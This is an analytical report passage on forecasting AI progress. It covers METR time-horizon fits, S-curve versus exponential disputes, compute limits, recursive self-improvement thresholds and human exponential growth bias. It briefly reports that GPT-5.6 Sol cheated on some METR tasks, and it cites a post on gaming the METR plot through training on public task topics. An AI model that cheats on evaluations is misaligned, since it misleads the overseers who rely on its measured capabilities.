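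The researchers also tried a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's curve as a special case. Its error was 2,874.67, more than eight times that of METR's curve. If an analyst fits both curves by minimising the same error, the more flexible one cannot do worse. Its high error must therefore come largely from the fitting method, since the researchers fitted this model to the results on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons.

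The test was also in-sample, meaning that it scored the curves on the same 15 models used to fit them. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. Since the lower part of an S-curve is practically an exponential, the best S-curve will always fit the same data at least as well, even if growth is not slowing. Only later models can show whether the bend in the fitted S-curve is real.

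Later results went against the S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the METR figures of the time, 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, imply a ceiling of between three and four hours. In December 2025, METR had published a value of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, but this model was not among the 15 models. The range around that value included values below the ceiling.

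Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in the month the preprint appeared. Even the lower end of METR's range, five hours, was above the implied ceiling. METR's more cautious estimates for this model were also above it, at 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks and a little over 5 hours after a further adjustment for errors in task length. METR's new task set gives recent models longer horizons, but it raised GPT-5's by 55%, which suggests that the new tasks explain only part of a more than threefold gap. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about values above 16 hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, plots the next model after the analysis against the S-curve and remarks that exponentials eventually flatten, but not necessarily when someone analyses them.

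METR's seven-month exponential did poorly on the same test. A doubling every 196 days from the original estimate of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 gives less than four hours by February 2026. A doubling every 131 days from the revised estimate of 3.5 minutes gives about 16 hours. Opus 4.6's result was much closer to the faster trend, which is evidence against both an early plateau and the slower exponential.

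Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a forecast of their own. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and asked others to compare the rival curves as new data came in. Their preferred model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology, stays close to METR's projection until about July 2026, so the releases of February and May do not test its plateau. They also fairly criticized METR's evidence. METR had reported an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, and had shown detailed comparisons with only two other curve shapes. A high R² is easy to get when the horizons range from seconds to hours. METR's combined series in January 2026 had an only slightly lower R², even though its slope since 2024 was more than twice its average slope since 2019.

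### Epoch AI's forecasting test

A fairer test keeps the later results out of the fit. Epoch AI ran one in April 2026, using expanding-window cross-validation on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and two indices Epoch built, one from mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch fitted a curve to the earliest results, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. It then added one more result to the fit and repeated the process until no later results were left to predict. Epoch decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cut-off, a period long enough for a real forecast but short enough to test with a few years of data.

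Eight curves competed. The simplest was a single straight line, which for METR's logged horizons means ordinary exponential growth in hours. One candidate used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and another was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The remaining five curved upwards, from a gentle

y = a + t(b + c · ln t)

through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential to the hyperbola

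y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

which reaches infinity at the date t₀.

On the first three measures, the pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch repeated the test with only record-setting models, then with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then with daily values of the best score so far. The main conclusions held each time. It was less clear which accelerating curve was best. Epoch removed observations, one or a few at a time, to see whether the best curve would change, and several upward-bending curves came close to the best on each of the three measures. Epoch therefore concludes that progress accelerated but does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

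Epoch designed the test to look for acceleration, so it is a weaker check for a slowdown. None of the eight candidates was an S-curve, and Epoch allowed the five curved ones to bend only upwards, so only the candidates made of separate straight pieces could have shown a slowdown. The winning pair of lines also relies on hindsight. The earliest forecasts for METR's horizon in Epoch's test start from January 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until that September, so nobody could have drawn the second line in January. A planner can extend that line now but can't use it to predict when the trend will next break.

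Epoch suggests that WeirdML V2 scores stayed on one line because of the test's unusual conditions. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on working this way. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so it is easy to train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in slope.

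### The dispute over the 2024 acceleration

Lewis suspects that the tests changed more than the pace of progress did. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's task set consists of short, single-step software tasks, and the rest are much longer. When he plotted the share of tasks completed against the models' release dates, the line bent upwards at about 25%, close to where models had finished the short tasks and moved on to the long ones.

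A long task is roughly a chain of short steps, so small improvements on each step compound. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on single-step tasks rises by 5 percentage points, but its success rate on 20-step tasks rises from 12% to 36%. Long tasks therefore show larger differences between models, and steady progress could look faster on them than on short tasks.

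Lewis finds a similar pattern in the other measures. The ECI benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. In Epoch's mathematics index, the only component from before 2024 also separates models 30 to 40% less sharply than the others. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so it does not combine old and new tests, and its trend does not accelerate. If Lewis is right, the three accelerating measures share a distortion, so they do not confirm one another. He calls this evidence far from conclusive.

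A direct test would give each of METR's tasks its own slope, so that a shift toward tasks with steeper slopes no longer looks like faster progress. If the bend then disappeared, that would strongly support Lewis. In March 2026, METR listed per-task slopes as a reasonable change that was not feasible in that analysis. Nguyen and Fithian's model does not settle the matter because it gives every task the same slope, although it allows difficulty to rise unevenly with task length.

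Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same months could also help separate the two explanations. Release dates alone cannot, because reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and many of the new benchmarks all arrived at about the same time. If Epoch is right, non-reasoning models released after 2024 should have stayed on the slower line, even on long tasks. If Lewis is right, any model that has got past the short tasks should climb quickly, whether or not it reasons.

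Under either explanation, the recent slope is a better basis for forecasting METR's horizon than the average since 2019. If progress really accelerated, the recent rate is the one to extend. If the long tasks only make progress look faster, they will probably keep doing so, because the tasks still to come are also long. The dispute matters more to a planner who wants to use the same rate for a different capability, because the explanations differ on whether AI progress in general has sped up.

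The size of the more recent speed-up at Anthropic depends partly on which models are counted. METR estimated it at 1.9 times on the company's own index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR also included new models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

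A trend that fits one measure well can still predict another badly. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This counts against using METR's doubling time for everyday research, but it doesn't show that METR fitted its line badly, because METR's tasks are tidier.

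### Why the newest points decide little

The latest models would be the best test of any curve, but METR's tasks are too short to measure them well. None takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated.

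A few tasks can therefore determine a model's result. On METR's private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to the 7 hours 11 minutes mentioned above. Almost all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a public set of five research-engineering tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the jump simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

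The data were also sparse in 2025. *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of that year's leading models. According to the post, the topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally.

METR probably also overestimates the length of the longest tasks. When many estimates contain random errors, the largest tend to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough adjustment by METR lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Counting every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

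Cheating makes the newest values even harder to use. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a range as wide as 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of growth at one doubling every 131 days. The results for this model could therefore be used to support either a curve that levels off at 12 hours or one that bends sharply upwards.

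### A checklist for published fits

A reader can check a published trend in a few minutes:

- Find out what the vertical axis measures, and whether the analyst minimised errors in raw units or in logarithms.
- Look for the starting date. Move it by a year, or drop the first model, and see how much the doubling time changes.
- Check which models are in the fit, and whether any recent ones are missing or unavailable to the public.
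- Ask whether the old and new models took the same tasks, and whether the trend bends where one set of tasks gives way to another.
- Look for predictions of results that the analyst had not used in the fit. A high R² is no substitute.
- Make sure the rival curves had a fair chance, with the same data, the same measure of error, and at least one candidate that could slow down and one that could speed up.
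- Count the tasks near the newest values, find out how the testers scored cheating, and see whether the conclusion survives without those values.

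## Judging whether the trend will continue

A fitted curve describes growth that has already happened. Extending it assumes that whatever caused the growth will keep working at the same rate. Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth have different causes, so a planner who knows what drives AI progress has some grounds for choosing between them even when the data fit more than one of them.

### The growth equation

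A single equation can produce all three curves:

dA/dt = k · A^φ

Here A is the level of a technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is the effort put into improving it. The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. If φ is 0, capability does not affect the speed, and growth is linear. If φ is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic.

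Each advance gives researchers better tools for the next one, which raises φ. But researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones for later, which lowers φ.

Suppose that effort stays constant and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before it:

| φ | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
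| 0 (linear) | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 (exponential) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 (hyperbolic) | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months.

In practice effort grows, because AI companies hire more researchers and buy more chips every year. If k grows exponentially, A eventually does too, even when φ is below 1. With φ at 0.5, for example, the growth rate of A settles at twice the growth rate of k. An exponential trend is therefore weak evidence that capability drives its own growth. The trend may instead come from companies multiplying their inputs, in which case it will slow when input growth slows.

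In other industries, steady growth has usually taken ever more research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found this pattern, with φ well below 1, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

The value of φ also depends on the scale, as does whether growth is called linear or exponential. The same steady progress has a φ of 0 when measured on the ECI and 1 when measured in hours of time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues apply the equation to algorithmic efficiency, which has natural units. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled.

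### Computing power, money and better methods

Developers improve AI models by training them with more computing power, or compute, and by using that compute more efficiently. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast these inputs and the resources behind them have grown:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold |
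| Computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, first stage of training only | 3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all stages | 3.5- to 10-fold |

Every one of these grows exponentially, yet the ECI rises in a roughly straight line. The reason is that returns to compute are logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that

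ECI = constant + 6.5 · ln(effective compute)

A tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, whether the model starts at 100 or 140. Each further 15 points therefore requires ten times as much compute as the last, unless methods improve. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds about 10 points a year, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency adds another 7. The total of 17 points a year is close to the actual pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which scored 20 points higher and came out less than 14 months later.

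This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so a slope measured across models of different ages may include gains that came from the methods rather than from compute. Whatever the exact slope, a straight line on the ECI takes effort that multiplies every year, though it may look like the product of steady effort.

Money is the most obvious limit on the trend. If a training run cost $1 billion and spending tripled each year, a run would cost $1 trillion in a little over six years. Revenue that also tripled each year could cover this for a while, but AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment, so growth could stop earlier if investors lost confidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe the eventual limit as running out of GDP.

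Data centres also need power and land. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The supply of chips is another limit. Training compute has grown faster than that supply, which is possible only while the largest training runs take a rising share of the chips. That share could still rise, because final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. But companies need those experiments to find better methods.

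Slower growth in compute would probably also slow the improvement in methods, because some new methods improve efficiency only at a large scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimated efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

### What a compute slowdown would do to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn a slowdown of this kind into dates. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve through experiments, which also use compute. Both sources of progress then depend on the same input, and the three researchers derive a simple rule:

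future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

They applied the rule to OpenAI, using the company's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In this forecast, compute grows at nearly its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer at higher reliability because more of the growth needed to reach it falls after 2028.

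To check the link between compute and horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost in a straight line across about four orders of magnitude of compute, with much the same slope in both families, though it levelled off slightly at the top. Part of the levelling arose because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text. After they corrected for this, a single slope explained 95% of the remaining variation. If the remaining levelling is real, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

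The forecast starts from the seven-month doubling time, but horizons have since grown faster than that. If they double every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would reach one month around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow.

Growth in the horizon may also no longer be proportional to growth in compute. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report, which found that the speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute. A surge in experiments could explain some of it, since Whitfill and colleagues count those as well. But they assume that compute is the only bottleneck in research, which rules out any speed-up from AI systems doing the researchers' work. Adding human staff to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about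 45%, instead of 50%.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took a middle position. METR expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and extra investment in methods to partly offset this. It also expected growth to speed up again once horizons reached tens of hours, because AI would then automate a substantial part of AI research. The best models are now close to that level, so the slowdown and the speedup could arrive within a few years of each other.

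### Successive S-curves

Compute and money can also keep growing while the methods that use them run out. This is the theory that Ge, Bastani and Bastani propose in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, alongside the S-curve that later models outran. They treat capability as the product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. Their fit to METR's data has two:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

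"Base" is the quality of the underlying language model, "reasoning" is the quality of its training in reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. On this account, base models improved exponentially while developers added data and size, then began to level off because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning became the main source of improvement. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. After the second date, growth fades unless developers find a third technology.

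Ge and colleagues also prove a general result for any number n of technologies with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

Here x is time and α is the gap between inflection points. Long before the first inflection, all n factors grow exponentially, and the growth rate of the product is the sum of theirs. As each factor levels off, its growth rate drops out of the sum. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, and finally to nearly 0.

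On a logarithmic axis, such a product can only flatten, because the growth rate of every factor falls from the start. The curve of METR's horizons has instead steepened since 2024. The version fitted to the data avoids this problem because its formula includes a "1 +", which lets reasoning add almost nothing while it is poor and then raise the whole product once it is good enough. But this flexibility also means that the theory can fit a straight line, a slowdown or a speed-up, depending on when new technologies arrive and how strong they are. Its forecast of a plateau depends on the assumption that no further technology arrives, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

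There is little evidence from after June 2026. Kinniment and colleagues still found exponential growth in some capabilities in November 2026, which counts against an abrupt halt. Their finding does not rule out a gradual levelling off, because an S-curve keeps rising well past its inflection point.

The usual reply is that long trends have always been made up of such successions. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved, reached a limit and gave way to something faster, and the record kept rising through three or four generations. Someone who predicted a plateau each time a type of engine neared its limit would have been wrong several times. Ge and colleagues grant that breakthroughs in AI have also been common over the past decade.

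In the same example, the succession ended with the ramjet. Alexander puts its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor. The incentive to develop new AI methods is currently enormous, so the greater doubt is whether there will be enough ideas. Reinforcement learning is one candidate already in use, and Cunningham and colleagues say developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for it. They add that AI systems could help design future environments. A planner who sees gains from one method slowing should therefore check whether another method is already producing gains before lowering the forecast.

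### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander also proposes a rule for people who distrust all models of AI progress. If nothing at all is known about the cause of a trend, the best guess is that it will last about as long again as it already has. This persistence rule, often called Lindy's Law, rests on the idea that an observer comes upon the trend at a random point in its life. Such an observer is as likely to be in the first half as in the second. The chance that a trend of age T lasts at least another t years is then

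P = T/(T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The formula gives a 50% chance that the trend will last at least seven more years and a 22% chance that it will end within two.

The estimated chance that a trend will end soon depends heavily on when it started. Training compute has grown at roughly its present rate since 2010, and a 16-year trend has only an 11% chance of ending within two years. The faster growth in METR's time horizon and the ECI began in about 2024, so the chance for that trend, which is nearly three years old, is about 40%. A planner who wants to extend the recent doubling time should use the 40% figure, because that doubling time comes from the faster growth.

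The rule also estimates only when a trend will change, not whether growth will slow down or speed up. METR's seven-month trend had lasted five years when growth apparently sped up in 2024. The rule would have given a one-in-six chance of a change within the next year. One such case neither confirms nor refutes the rule, but a planner who had relied on it to exclude surprises would have been unprepared for the faster growth.

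The rule's main assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment and know nothing about its causes, is also doubtful. People are studying AI trends now because AI has become powerful and expensive, so the moment is not random. Forecasters can also at least estimate the limits on money, chips and electricity. Alexander himself prefers a proper model where one exists. The rule is most useful against someone who confidently claims that growth is about to stop but cannot say what will stop it.

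### When AI speeds up AI research

None of the causes described so far would make growth keep accelerating by itself. AI research could if AI systems did more of it, because better AI would find better methods, which would produce still better AI. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though some people use the term only when the research is fully automated. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation would not guarantee accelerating growth, because each new idea may be so much harder to find that progress slows.

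Their condition concerns growth with the number of staff and chips held constant. Under those conditions progress accelerates if φ, with the feedback included, is above 1. They rearrange this into a product of three numbers:

r · e · s > 1

The first, the return to research (r), is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually brings. The second, e, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. The third, s, is the number of ECI points that come from a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency. It equals 6.5, the slope in the earlier formula.

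Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The loop then sustains itself if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. In early 2025, the gain from AI tools had been roughly zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time, so a fourfold gain works out to a compound rate of 9% per point. That is below 15%, even though the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

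Small changes in the inputs would reverse this result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. Research effort may also have grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up. Correcting the slope could also raise the threshold. Llama and Qwen models needed about 4.6 times as much effective compute for each doubling of the horizon, whereas the ECI slope implies only 2.2 times if five points equal one doubling. A slope based on the Llama and Qwen result would raise the threshold to about 30%.

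The 9% is an average, and the recent effect may be larger. If engineers' entire gain came from the last eight of those 16 points, the recent figure would be 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of the nine authors call the calibration very loose and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

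A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, it has 60% of the required strength. Each gain from extra staff or chips therefore leads to further gains of 60% of its size, then 36%, and so on, which eventually bring the total to 2.5 times the original gain. Growth stays exponential, with a shorter doubling time.

### How much research AI is doing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote their own code, then used chatbots for short snippets, and then used agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues take several measures from it. The code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared human researchers' and Claude's choices about what to do next in a project, Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of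 the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

These figures measure how much AI systems do and how much their developers rely on them, not how much faster research advances. Developers can produce more code without making more progress, and a tiny share can still be small after growing a hundredfold. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, far below the Anthropic engineers' fourfold gain.

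AI has so far added little on tasks where progress is measurable. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes human contributors about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, mostly spent on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026. AI agents have made only small contributions to the project.

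*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it picks the apples there quickly and then has little left to do. Its first weeks would look like a huge gain in productivity, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rate for the whole tree.

Bottlenecks could also make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free only halves the total. Some methods also have a natural ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

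Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in AI capability as a whole. Claude Mythos Preview may be an early sign of such a narrow acceleration. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's index, but that on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks. Even a narrow acceleration would be a problem for a planner concerned with cyberattacks, because a computer can often check whether an attack has worked.

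### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback will soon become strong enough to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which puts it at 10 to 20% of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 60%, but most of the gap could come from the choice of survey. Replacing the Anthropic engineers' fourfold gain in their formula with the 1.4 to 2 times gain in METR's survey lowers the estimate to 14 to 29%.

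Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and that further progress will take exponentially more compute and money. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than before. Their model suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

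The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the same post quotes, draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later, he writes, one solved a problem that had carried a million-dollar prize. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at, where persistence uncovers many easy gains. The comparison is strongest for research whose results a computer can check easily, and weaker for new model designs, since testing one can take a large and expensive training run.

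In September 2026, Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. METR's report on Anthropic has since weakened that argument. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up it found there. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. He thinks this largely meets the company's own definition of recursive self-improvement. A doubled pace would not by itself meet the condition set by Cunningham and colleagues, which is that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

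METR's report also led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to shorten its timelines, as thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the project puts it higher. In August 2025, before METR's findings, the median forecast of the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among a group of experts and 8% among a group of experienced forecasters.

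Both sides of this dispute can explain a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If coding agents double researchers' productivity once, progress speeds up immediately and then slows again as ideas become harder to find. If AI improvements speed up AI research enough to sustain the loop, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of staff and chips. Since AI companies are adding both, outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart from capability scores alone. They would also need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research budgets are divided between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the companies to publish these figures.

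## How well people have extrapolated growth before

People usually greatly underestimate exponential growth when they extrapolate it without a formula. Experts have also underestimated the growth of solar power and progress on several AI benchmarks. Other AI forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, and some exponential trends ended soon after they had appeared steady.

### Exponential growth bias

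In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for 1970 to 1974, and asked them to estimate the value for 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000. Ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half of that. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

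Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe the error with a formula. If a series really multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by

α · e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and arrives at about 400. Even a straight line through the last two values would give 613. As the paper's title announces, showing people more of the series does not help.

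These experiments treat continued exponential growth as the right answer, which is debatable. A real pollution index that grew 150-fold in five years would shut factories or fill hospitals, so low answers may partly reflect good sense. Schonger and Sele point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) that most exponential growth meets a limit, and that an S-curve may be the better model in the long run.

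Asking about growth that has already happened avoids this problem. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies from the second half of March 2020. In the first, Americans estimated the number of coronavirus cases in their country on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

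In the second study, half the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than the other participants' estimates, and they supported social distancing more.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they again gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. Cases that double every three days grow 32-fold in 15 days. Even if the step-by-step group had estimated exactly that, the others would have estimated only about 12-fold growth, despite knowing the doubling time.

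The effects on support are less certain than the effects on the estimates. Chance alone would produce differences this large about once in 40 to 50 times, and the studies measured opinions rather than behaviour. Even correct arithmetic would not have produced a good forecast, because the doubling time lengthened. Confirmed US cases rose only about sixfold in the 15 days after 26 March.

### Graphs, logarithmic axes and doubling times

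People underestimate exponential growth less when the chart is well designed. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by giving a number. They extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. Using a logarithmic axis reduced the error, as did replacing the scattered points with a smooth curve. Points on AI charts are usually scattered, so a fitted line is worth adding before the charts are shown to decision-makers.

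A logarithmic axis can also mislead. *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, an experiment with students of the humanities and of formal sciences, found that both linear and logarithmic axes can strongly distort how people read a graph when they don't suit the context. A short lesson was most helpful to the students with more background in mathematics. A logarithmic axis makes it easy to see when a trend will reach a given level but hard to see how much larger that level is than the current one.

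Presenting the inverse of a growing quantity also helps. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), the bias shrank considerably when the numbers fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of the participants then extended the numerical series correctly. A time horizon can likewise be presented as the number of times a person has to step in during a project. A 40-hour project splits into 40 one-hour tasks, 20 two-hour tasks or 10 four-hour tasks, so each doubling of the horizon halves that number.

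The most useful result for safety planning comes from an earlier experiment by Schonger and Sele (2020), in which people judged the benefit of measures against an epidemic. Describing growth by its doubling time instead of its daily rate reduced the bias. When asked how much time the measures would gain, rather than how many cases they would prevent, the median participant answered correctly. This is a reason to present an AI forecast as a date and a number of months of warning rather than as a capability level.

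### Forecasts that were too low

In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, as The Economist recounted in 2024. Greenpeace had projected 921 gigawatts for 2030, which was also too low, since capacity reached 1,419 gigawatts in 2023. The IEA's projection implied a doubling about every six years. Capacity doubled about every two years until 2016 and a little less than every three years after that.

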